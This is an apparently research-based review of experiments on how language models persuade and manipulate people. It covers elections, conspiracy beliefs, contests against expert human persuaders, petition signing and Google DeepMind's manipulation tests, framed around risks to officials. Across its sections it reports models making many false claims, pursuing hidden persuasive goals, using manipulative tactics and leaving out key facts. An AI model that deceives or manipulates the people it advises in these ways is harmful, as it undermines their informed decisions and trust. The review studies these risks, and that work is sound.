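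Finally, the researchers estimated the effect of combining all of these methods. They used machine learning to select the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive, and found an average effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. In those conversations, the models made an average of 22.5 claims, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation.

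Those errors would give an expert a chance to notice that something was wrong. If 30% of claims are false, someone who checks three at random has about a 66% chance of finding at least one false claim, compared with 41% if only 16% are false. A minister's staff could check three claims in an afternoon, but an operator with two minutes would face the most persuasive version of the system without time for those checks.

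### Three national elections

On the same day, *Nature* published a study by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, who tested chatbots on voters before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 Americans said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two. The chatbot was instructed to be positive, respectful and factual. Participants knew it would try to persuade them.

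Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the effect of the traditional advertisements that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. The chatbot arguing for Trump had an effect of 1.5 points according to Waldron, but 2.3 points according to Czarnek in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved a candidate's opponents by about 10 points.

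Rand told AFP that roughly one person in ten in Canada and Poland changed their voting intention, and about one in 25 in the United States. An average shift of ten points can therefore change which side a noticeable minority of people choose. These were stated intentions, though, and The Star reports that only a third of the American effect remained after a month.

The gap between countries may be the most useful result for thinking about officials. Most Americans had held opinions about Trump for years, so they presumably had less to learn from a six-minute conversation than Canadians or Poles did about their candidates. If so, a minister with a settled position on a familiar question would be harder to persuade than one facing a new question, and crises tend to raise new questions.

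When the team forbade the chatbots to use facts, their persuasive effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland, according to Science in Poland. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those arguing for their opponents, although the team had instructed both to be factual.

### Newer models and the limits of adding facts

Two large studies suggested that facts make a model more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that asking the models for facts did not make them more persuasive overall. The study covered only two issues, a $15 federal minimum wage and lower in-state college fees for illegal immigrants. It measured the share of people who supported the chatbot's side, so the figures below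 are people per hundred.

All the models were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements. On immigration, for example, chatbots won over about 20 in every 100 people, compared with about 14 for a video advertisement. But the advertisement lasted a minute at most, while the typical conversation ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot, so some of the difference may reflect more time spent on the subject.

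Half of the conversations used a plain request to persuade, and the other half used the fact-seeking prompt that had worked best in the British study.

| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt asking for facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (August 2025) | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (August 2025) | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 (August 2025) | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 (August 2025) | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (November 2025) | 17.4 | 20.3 |
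| Gemini 3 (November 2025) | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 (November 2025) | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 (November 2025) | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the prompt helps Claude and Grok and harms GPT, but the evidence for the harm is stronger. In August, Claude and Grok gained less than one person per hundred, with a standard error of about 1.6, so the gains were statistically indistinguishable from zero. GPT-4.1 lost 4.4 people per hundred, well beyond what chance would explain. The gains for Claude and Grok were larger in November, but they also had wider margins of error.

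Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the disagreement with earlier work, the first being that they tested different models. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) lends this some support. Its researchers used the British study's persuasion prompt and 60 of its issues with a newer model, and counted 2.0 claims per message, compared with an average of 0.7 in the British study. If newer models already fill their replies with facts, telling them to do so would add little. But this wasn't a controlled comparison, and the explanation wouldn't account for why GPT got worse.

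The other reason is that the election study took facts away instead of asking for more. A model forbidden to mention facts might argue badly in every respect, so its failure doesn't prove that extra facts help.

To look for other explanations, Chen and colleagues had a model rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten strategies. Calls to action, such as urging someone to phone their representative, were associated with larger shifts in opinion, and openly rebutting the person with smaller ones. Citing sources and numbers showed no association. GPT-5 used far more calls to action with the plain prompt, which might explain why it did so well with that prompt. But Chen and colleagues accept that these are only associations. A chatbot may suggest phoning a representative because the person already seems to agree, and may start rebutting because they don't.

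### Talking people out of conspiracy beliefs

Experiments on conspiracy theories help answer the question about facts. They are also closer to high-stakes decisions in one way, because they measure whether someone thinks a statement is true, whereas the political studies mostly measure support for a policy or candidate. For example, a minister's decision on whether to close a dam depends largely on whether the minister believes it is unsafe.

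In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the specific evidence they gave. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. A model can therefore be both persuasive and accurate, at least when it is arguing for something true.

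In November 2026 the same three researchers tested which parts of the conversation mattered by removing one at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 American believers (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026, *Just the Facts*). In the first, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points, from 80.5 to 69.6. When the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Presenting the conversation as a debate, or asking the model to inform people instead of persuading them, made no detectable difference.

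One version asked for the shortest possible replies, which halved the word count and cut the claims per conversation from 26 to 18. At the British study's rate of 0.3 points per claim, the effect should have fallen by about 2.6 points. Instead it was 2.7 points larger, with a plausible range from 1.5 points smaller to 6.9 points larger. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted claims differently and measured different things. One possible explanation for the conflicting results is that a persuader needs some relevant facts, but adding more stops helping beyond a certain number.

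A second experiment included a control group and used the newer GPT-5.2. The standard conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points in the control group. Among people who had thought their theory more likely true than false, 23% ended up thinking it more likely false, compared with 1.5% of the control group. As in the British study, much of the effect did not depend on conversation, since a single tailored message was about 79% as effective.

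The effect also did not depend on people deferring to a machine. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the method works even when people think they are talking to a human. In *Just the Facts*, people who trusted AI moved further, but those with low trust still moved by more than 10 points. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds did not clearly weaken the effect. However, Costello and colleagues' test could not have detected a difference smaller than six or seven points, and *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing persuasive intent does reduce persuasion.

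### Talking people into them

Language models can strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. In the four experiments reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. On average, GPT-4o raised belief about as much as it lowered it, whether or not the researchers had removed its safeguards. Of three newer models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points when arguing for a theory and lowered it by 17 when arguing against. The corresponding figures were 16 and 25 for Gemini 3 Pro, and 21 and 19 for Grok 4.

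GPT-5.2 was the exception: it usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, compared with 41% for Claude, 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini when they argued for a theory. The researchers had explicitly allowed every model to invent evidence, so the difference came from the models themselves.

In one experiment, researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information. It failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations, often because the facts led it to argue against the theory instead. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its usual effect by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context, just as the briefing on the ageing dam leaves out the seepage report. Telling a model to be truthful therefore helps, but it can't guarantee that the overall picture is truthful.

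When the researchers corrected the false claims straight afterwards, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. People were more cautious in public than in private. After a model argued against a theory, the share who said they would post something in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for one, the share rose by only about 9 points, which may have been due to chance. An official who has privately come to believe something false may likewise hesitate to sign a document that says so, although these were mock posts that nobody published.

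Some people were much easier to persuade than others. In the most persuadable quarter of participants, final belief differed by 39 points between those who heard the case for a theory and those who heard the case against it. In the least persuadable quarter, the gap was 17.5 points. People who trusted AI changed their beliefs more in both directions, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. People with more education were only slightly harder to persuade, and age and politics made no reliable difference. A degree is not expertise in the question at hand, so these results are weak evidence of how an engineer would respond to false claims about a dam.

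## Experiments that match models against human persuaders

An opinion shift of ten points is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person would have achieved in the same conversation. Officials already hear from lobbyists, campaigners and their own aides, so what a language model adds depends partly on whether it is more persuasive than these people. Comparisons up to early 2025 mostly found models and humans about equally persuasive. Newer models have since been more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers in typed conversation, apparently largely because they wrote more.

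### Early ties

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined experiments that compared models directly with people. The researchers searched five databases for work up to May 2025 and kept seven studies, with 17,422 participants and twelve separate comparisons. Because the studies used different scales, they converted every result into standard deviations. On average, models were more persuasive than people by 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If people's opinions vary with a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, the average lead is half a point and the top of the interval is about two points.

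The twelve comparisons behind the average varied, and about three-quarters of that variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Five comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by 2025, and seven used a single written message with no conversation. When Hölbling and colleagues analyzed the model, format and topic together, models did much better in conversations than with single messages. But that analysis estimated six numbers from only twelve comparisons, and it also implied that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, so it is weak evidence.

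Most of the human writers in those studies were not professionals. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) showed 4,955 Americans messages written by either political consultants or GPT-4. The messages argued for or against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that American elections are rigged. GPT-4's messages moved readers 2 to 3 points further on average. Nearly all of that lead came from messages associated with the political right, and the consultants did about as well as GPT-4 on messages associated with the left. Telling GPT-4 to write as a supporter of the reader's own party made no significant difference overall.

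### Debates with and without personal data

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate online against either GPT-4 or another participant. Software paired the debaters, chose a topic such as school uniforms, and assigned the sides at random. The debaters wrote an opening statement, a rebuttal and a conclusion in about ten minutes. Some debaters, both human and AI, could see their opponent's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics.

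Without that information, GPT-4 did about as well as people did. The odds that someone would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 22% higher when the opponent was GPT-4, but the interval ran from 16% lower to 77% higher. With the information, the odds were 81% higher than in ordinary debates between humans, which chance would rarely produce. An odds ratio of this kind translates into a win rate:

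win rate = 1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

In other words, GPT-4 with personal data was the more persuasive opponent in about 64 of every 100 comparisons that had a winner.

The original paper reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal data than without it. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reported a calculation error in that comparison. The correct result just misses the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.07, not 0.04 as first reported), and the interval runs from 3% lower odds to 128% higher. GPT-4 with personal data still beat the humans, but the experiment no longer shows that the data were the reason. The corrected result fits better with the much larger British study, in which personal data added less than half a point.

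### A quiz with money at stake

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion with a quiz. Quiz answers can be checked, so the study could show whether persuasion left people better or worse informed, which a study of opinions cannot. They paid 888 quiz takers for correct answers and 354 human persuaders for getting a quiz taker to choose a particular answer. Each quiz had ten questions with two options, and the persuader was either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, software secretly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The quiz takers knew that the persuader might be human or AI, and might or might not be helpful.

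| Quiz taker's partner | Correct when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Overall, quiz takers chose the answer Claude was pushing 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. The gap was about 10 points for wrong answers and 3.5 for right ones, so Claude both helped and harmed quiz takers more than people did. The larger gap for wrong answers may be weak evidence about deception, since quiz takers working alone got 70.2% right and had more room to get worse than to improve. Most quiz takers chose the wrong answer less than half the time when Claude argued for it.

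The Chinese model DeepSeek v3 did less well. Its overall lead of about three points over human persuaders could have been chance, although it beat them by 6.5 points when arguing for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues reused the human persuaders from the earlier experiment, so this comparison is less reliable than one that randomly assigned participants to DeepSeek or a human.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank by about one point with each question, from about 13 points at the start of the quiz to roughly four by the tenth question. The human persuaders held steady. Most of Claude's decline came from questions on which it argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had seen Claude argue for an answer they were confident was wrong, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference.

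An official could learn to distrust a bad adviser in the same way, but only by noticing that its advice was wrong. Claude argued for the wrong answer on about half the questions, many of which the quiz takers could answer themselves. An attacker who tampered with an adviser would presumably leave its advice sound most of the time, and the official may not know the right answer when the advice is wrong.

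### Champions and professionals

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited expert humans, who were far stronger opponents for the models. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions. The researchers used leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and told them all to rely on facts and evidence.

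| Human persuaders | Background | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | Ordinary members of the survey panel | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Competitors from world debating championships | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Staff of a British fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 5.9 |

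The humans had time to prepare and financial reasons to try hard. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised on real persuadees for about an hour and a half and competed for £1,000 bonuses. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and had a week to prepare. They moved opinions by 6.9 points compared with the control group, so the AI's effect was nearly twice theirs.

Hackenburg and colleagues looked for exceptional people who were better than the models but hidden by the averages, and found none. The debaters differed so little that the analysis could not detect any spread in their skill, so the researchers used a standard deviation of 0.7 points from the other groups. On that figure, a debater two standard deviations above the average would gain only 1.4 points of the 4.6 needed to match the models.

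The humans' choice of style doesn't explain why they lost either. In 71% of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the humans' other conversations, and the AI outperformed them by 6.0 points.

For an organisation that already pays people to persuade, a model's lower price may matter as much as its greater persuasiveness. At £140 an hour, a typical 14-minute conversation with a canvasser costs about £33, and a model can hold thousands of conversations at once. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that campaigns, companies and states will be able to use models to replace their human persuaders as well as to assist them. If every side has access to the best models, they add, influence could pass to the companies that build them, because those companies decide what positions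 the models will argue for. A supplier that can influence an official through a model's advice could then also shape the debate around the official's decision.

### The test that removed the lead

In the second experiment, returning debaters received a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The AI still led by 4.1 points. In an analysis that compared each group only with AI conversations from the same experiment, the lead before coaching had been 6.0 points, so the coaching may have helped a little. But only 43 debaters took part in the coached round, and they may have been the keenest.

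The researchers also slowed the AI down. Left alone, the models wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters had averaged about 50 words and taken about a minute and a half. In a constrained version, the researchers aimed for 51 words and 92 seconds per message. The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers reset the requested length every day. If the debaters' average is E, and a model has averaged M words over a share p of the planned conversations, the new target is:

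target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

Suppose a model averages 57 words over the first 40% of its conversations. The target for the rest becomes (51 − 0.4 × 57) ÷ 0.6 = 47 words, which would bring the final average down to 51. The constrained models actually averaged 55 words and 92 seconds.

Compared with the unconstrained AI, the constrained AI was 4.2 points less persuasive and the coached debaters were 4.1 points less persuasive. At a human pace, frontier models therefore argued about as well as some of the best debaters in the world.

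The test cannot separate the effect of length from that of speed, because the researchers changed both together. The models may also be worse at writing 50-word messages than 300-word ones. Still, the test is the best available evidence on where the models' lead comes from, and GPT-4's earlier debates are consistent with it. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of those debates, so it wrote less than its human opponents, and without personal data it did not clearly beat them.

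If models lead because they deliver more material, their lead should shrink where people can deliver as much. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, and people could not type while waiting for a reply. They accept that this may have slowed the humans down. A lobbyist who sends a minister a prepared ten-page brief does not face these limits, nor does a colleague in a control room, who can speak perhaps 300 words in the two minutes an operator has to decide, about as many as one of the AI's messages. The experiments show that models beat people who are typing, but they are weaker evidence of how models compare with people who speak or prepare their case in advance.

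### Many claims, true or false

Longer messages might persuade because they contain more information, or because they seem more thoughtful or friendly. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the first explanation. The unconstrained AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the constrained AI made about 12. When the researchers slowed the AI, the people it tried to persuade gave lower ratings for how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned, each by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they had enjoyed the conversation fell by only six or seven points.

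Claim density also predicted persuasion among the humans. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in average effect. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the AI persuaders led by 0.9 points, with an interval from 3.0 points in the AI's favour to 1.1 in the humans'. The 89% figure should be read with some caution, because averages over hundreds of conversations hide most of the variation between individuals, and the researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims.

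The relationship is logarithmic, so each tripling of the number of claims should add about the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37, roughly a tripling, was associated with a gain of 4.2 points. Another gain of that size would take more than 110 claims, which few people would sit through. At the constant rate of 0.3 points per claim from the earlier British study, the 25 extra claims would have added 7.5 points. This flattening may help explain why asking newer models for more facts did not reliably make them more persuasive in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

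The data don't show why extra claims help. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, which is one of the shortcuts on Petty and Cacioppo's peripheral route.

Accuracy made little difference to persuasion. The number of accurate claims explained 75% of the differences between groups, less than the total number of claims did. Persuadees could barely tell when a persuader was making false claims. The correlation between the share of claims that were inaccurate and the feeling that the partner had "lied or made things up" was only 0.05. People felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. A listener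 therefore relied on whoever had built and instructed the model for accurate information, usually without realising it.

Two other explanations for the AI's success have less support. Liu and colleagues suggested that models win by sounding certain. Their evidence was that Claude used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely" than people did, and that quiz takers complied more when it used them. In the 2026 contest, however, the AI used fewer such words than the humans, and adjusting for them did not reduce its lead. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an experiment on lifestyle choices in which people found GPT-4 more pleasant than human persuaders and liked its practical suggestions, such as particular vegan brands. But GPT-4 also wrote four times as many sentences as the humans, so volume could also explain that result.

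### Whether people argue back

A rival explanation is that people argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of taste, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner who took the opposite view. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some people that their partner was human. Those who thought they were talking to an AI used "but" and "however" less often, gave fewer reasons for their own position, and were persuaded more.

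The proposed reason is that people see little point in trying to persuade an AI. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than people, and many described its position as fixed in advance. Arguing back matters because it makes people think of new reasons for what they already believe. When the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading it, they argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. Tomaino reports that the AI also lost its advantage when participants could not reply to its message.

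The GPT-4 debates offer some support. Salvi and colleagues found that people who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position, although they might have decided it was an AI because its arguments were good. Participants defended an assigned side and on average drifted towards it, except when they faced GPT-4 with access to personal data about them. This drift would be expected if arguing for a position strengthens belief in it.

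The idea that people argue less with an AI explains the 2026 results less well. The number of claims accounts for most of the gap by itself, and it also accounts for differences among the human persuaders, where there was no machine to recognise. Reduced arguing may still have played a part. Persuadees weren't told whether their partner was human, but many may have guessed, since people recognised GPT-4 about three times in four in the earlier debates and a 294-word reply within a second is a strong hint. Persuadees also rated the constrained AI 7.5 points more human, so it may have lost some of its persuasive power because people argued with it more.

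The conspiracy experiments also point the other way. Boissin and colleagues found that the conversations worked even when people thought they were talking to a human. Someone who has spent years on a conspiracy theory may argue with anyone, while few people feel strongly about the best time to exercise.

The two explanations can also work together. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may have given persuadees less opportunity to question or rebut the claims. Volume seems to explain the larger part of the AI's lead in their experiments. Reduced arguing may matter more for an official who consults an AI adviser, because the official knows from the start that it is a machine and has no particular wish to persuade it.

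### Donations, and opinions months later

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 human canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, persuadees could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The researchers told Claude to explain concretely what a single donation achieves, since earlier work had found that this kind of information moves people to act.

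Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, compared with 6.6 pence for the canvassers. Claude's lead came partly from persuading more people to give, by six percentage points, and partly from larger gifts, which were 12.9 pence higher among those who gave. The people they tried to persuade also rated Claude above the canvassers on every technique the researchers asked about, most of all on helping them plan how they would act. These ratings are a poor guide to which technique worked, because people who felt convinced may have rated everything highly.

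People were making a choice with real money, which is better evidence about behaviour than another opinion scale. But the money was a pound they had just received, and the cause was one most people approve of. The canvassers were also working by text rather than in person. The result shows that the AI can outperform human persuaders at changing what people do as well as what they think, at least when acting costs very little.

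In September 2026 the researchers recontacted the persuadees, and 2,782 of them rated the policy questions again, five to ten months after talking to their partners.

| | Straight after the conversation | Five to ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI on opinions | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Effect of human persuaders on opinions | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (not detectable) |

The AI was still 1.5 points ahead, so its larger initial effect had not faded faster. But when people from the fourth experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they donated.

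The persuasive effect seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. In the earlier British study, about 40% of it remained after a month. At that rate, almost none would remain after ten months, but about 14% did in the other study. The two studies used different models and questions, so the comparison is rough. The remaining effect, though small, suggests that some participants had changed their minds and were not just being polite to the researchers.

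A single conversation would therefore barely change a minister's view of a long-running policy. An AI adviser that the minister consults every week might have more influence, but none of these experiments tested whether repeated conversations would maintain an effect, strengthen it or, as in the quiz, weaken it.

### From volunteers to officials

All of this evidence comes from paid volunteers who agreed to spend several minutes typing to a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues divided their persuadees into 49 groups and found that the AI's lead held in 45, but none of the groups included people who would never sign up for such a conversation. The experiments also left out the persuaders an official is most likely to meet, such as politicians, negotiators and experienced salespeople, and none of the persuaders already knew the persuadee. A permanent secretary who has worked with a minister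 for three years has credibility that a debater can't build in 14 minutes, so a model may be less persuasive than the permanent secretary even if it outperforms the debater.

Speech might also change how models compare with human persuaders, but nobody yet knows in which direction. People may be more persuasive face to face, where they can build rapport and draw on their standing. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies where video added little to the persuasiveness of political messages, and where high-quality listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

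No study in this group used officials as persuadees. The closest evidence is a comparison, in the 2026 contest, between persuadees who knew more about the issue and those who knew less. The AI led the human persuaders by 5.4 points among the better informed and 7.0 among the less informed, a drop of a little under a quarter. But these figures measure the gap between AI and human persuaders, which could narrow because well-informed people resist both. The persuadees were also members of the public, whereas a dam engineer knows much more about seepage than a well-read volunteer does and has to answer for the decision afterwards.

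## Experiments in which people act or choose

An official may agree that a dam should close but never sign the order to close it. Most persuasion experiments don't measure whether people act, but several recent ones have measured what people sign, buy or choose. They found that a short conversation can change simple actions a good deal, sometimes with little change in opinion, though the participants had little to lose by acting.

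### Signing a petition

Hackenburg and colleagues ran their petition study in two rounds with 14,779 British adults. The models argued for real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and facial recognition, and had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. The conversations lasted about seven minutes. In the first round, in September 2025, the share of people who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than in a control group that discussed a neutral topic. In the second round, in March 2026, it was 19.7 points higher.

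The models had less success with an action that took more effort. In the first round, people could raise money for the organisation behind the petition by clicking a screen up to 100 times, at 3p a click. Those who had talked to a persuasive model made only 2.3 more clicks than the control group, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

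### Why opinions and actions came apart

In the second round, support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations, which is too little to explain the extra signatures. Suppose that support follows a bell curve and that people sign once their support passes some threshold. The curve is about 0.40 high at its peak, so the largest share of people that such a shift could carry across any threshold is:

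0.15 × 0.40 = 0.06

That is six people in a hundred, but the models gained about 20 extra signers per hundred. Most of those extra signers must have had some reason other than liking the petition more.

An exploratory analysis by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already supported it. Political scientists call the second effect mobilisation. The models seem to have raised support a little and also lowered the threshold of support at which people act. A minister who privately favours closing a dam but has put off the decision could be mobilised in the same way.

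The researchers also tested whether the versions of the conversation that changed opinions most also won the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first round and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few versions, these estimates are imprecise. The first is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55, and the second with one as high as 0.8. The study found no evidence of a link, but it can't rule out a fairly strong one.

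The results on facts are better evidence that opinions and actions respond to different things. In the first round, versions that people said taught them more also changed opinions more (a correlation of 0.87), but they did not win more signatures (−0.15). In the second round, the researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Telling the models to give facts about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing opinions but the least effective for getting signatures.

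| Strategy | What the model tried to do | Rise in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Choose freely among all the other strategies | 23.7 |
| Planning | Get the person to decide when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Growing commitment | Lead the person from shared values to an explicit pledge | 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | Present evidence and expert findings | 16.2 |

Four other strategies fell in between: stirring emotion, appealing to the person's identity, raising the prospect of regret, and explaining what one person's action achieves. Even the weakest strategy achieved most of the effect of the strongest, so getting someone into the conversation may matter more than the choice of technique. Someone who uses an AI adviser is already in conversation with it. The adviser could also help with planning in ways that look like ordinary service, such as drafting the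 closure order and suggesting that the minister sign it before the noon meeting.

Signing a petition is still very different from giving an order. The people who signed gave up little more than their contact details, and nobody would ever ask them to justify it. A minister has to get a decision past lawyers and colleagues first, and may have to defend it to an inquiry years later.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

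Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to separate fair persuasion from manipulation, which the petition study did not do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with the company's Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. Two-thirds of them then talked for at least five turns to a model with a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics, and in the other half they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or make up information. The remaining third of participants instead turned over cards that favoured one side. The results therefore measure the chatbot's effect beyond that of one-sided reading, which is a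 harder test than comparison with a neutral chat.

Each experiment covered one of three subjects:

- **Public policy.** People considered a national policy, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with direct payments. They could then sign a petition and donate some of a £3 bonus.
- **Finance.** People divided an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to consult a professional adviser, and stake a £1 bonus on the split they had chosen.
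- **Health.** People chose between two food supplements, one of them more effective but with a higher risk of side effects. They could then ask to consult a health adviser, and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

Participants in the other two countries had similar sums at stake. The model had the most influence in finance and the least in health.

| Subject | Beliefs, compared with the cards | Petition or request for advice | Own money |
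|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions of the model changed more | Both versions won more signatures | No detectable difference |
| Finance | Both versions changed more; the version told to manipulate strengthened more | No detectable difference | Both versions led more people to stake the bonus |
| Health | The version told to manipulate reversed more; the other strengthened fewer | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |

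The weak result in health may be due as much to the cards as to the model. The researchers presented the health cards as reviews from a focus group, and the cards worked unusually well. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious.

The measures of action are also hard to interpret. People saw only a petition that matched their final view, so extra signatures could reflect changed views rather than a greater readiness to act. In the finance experiment, people staked the bonus on their own split between the funds, and discussing the funds may just have made them more confident in it.

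Participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, their beliefs strengthened less, but they were more likely to make a commitment or give up money. These figures include people who saw only the cards, so they may reflect a general willingness to commit rather than a response to AI. Either way, a test on British volunteers is a poor guide to how officials in Delhi would behave.

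No participant could lose more than a few pounds, although Akbulut and colleagues call the three topics high-stakes. The funds and supplements were fictitious, so participants could not already know anything about them. A treasury official investing a real reserve would know the funds' track records, or have staff who did.

### Attempted and successful manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish how often a model uses manipulative tactics (its propensity to manipulate) from how often people change their beliefs or behaviour (its efficacy). To measure propensity, they had another language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. The model being tested used at least one tactic in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only the goal. If replies were independent, a conversation with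 five replies from the model given only the goal would contain at least one tactic about 37% of the time (1 − 0.912⁵).

The first version used these tactics more than three times as often as the second, but the two had about the same effect on policy views and petition signing. Some tactics may backfire, since people changed less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt. They changed more in conversations where it made them doubt their surroundings or disparaged other people. These are correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

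A safety test that only counted tactics would therefore rate one version as much more dangerous than the other, even though they influenced people about equally. It could also miss manipulation that uses none of the eight tactics, such as leaving a seepage report out of a minister's briefing on a dam.

A smaller experiment also found that giving a model a hidden goal was enough to sway people's choices. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss imaginary choices with GPT-4o. Some choices were financial, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and others were emotional, such as how to respond to criticism at work. Each had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a cheap tracker with an expensive subscription. The researchers gave some versions of the model a hidden goal of steering people to a particular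 harmful option.

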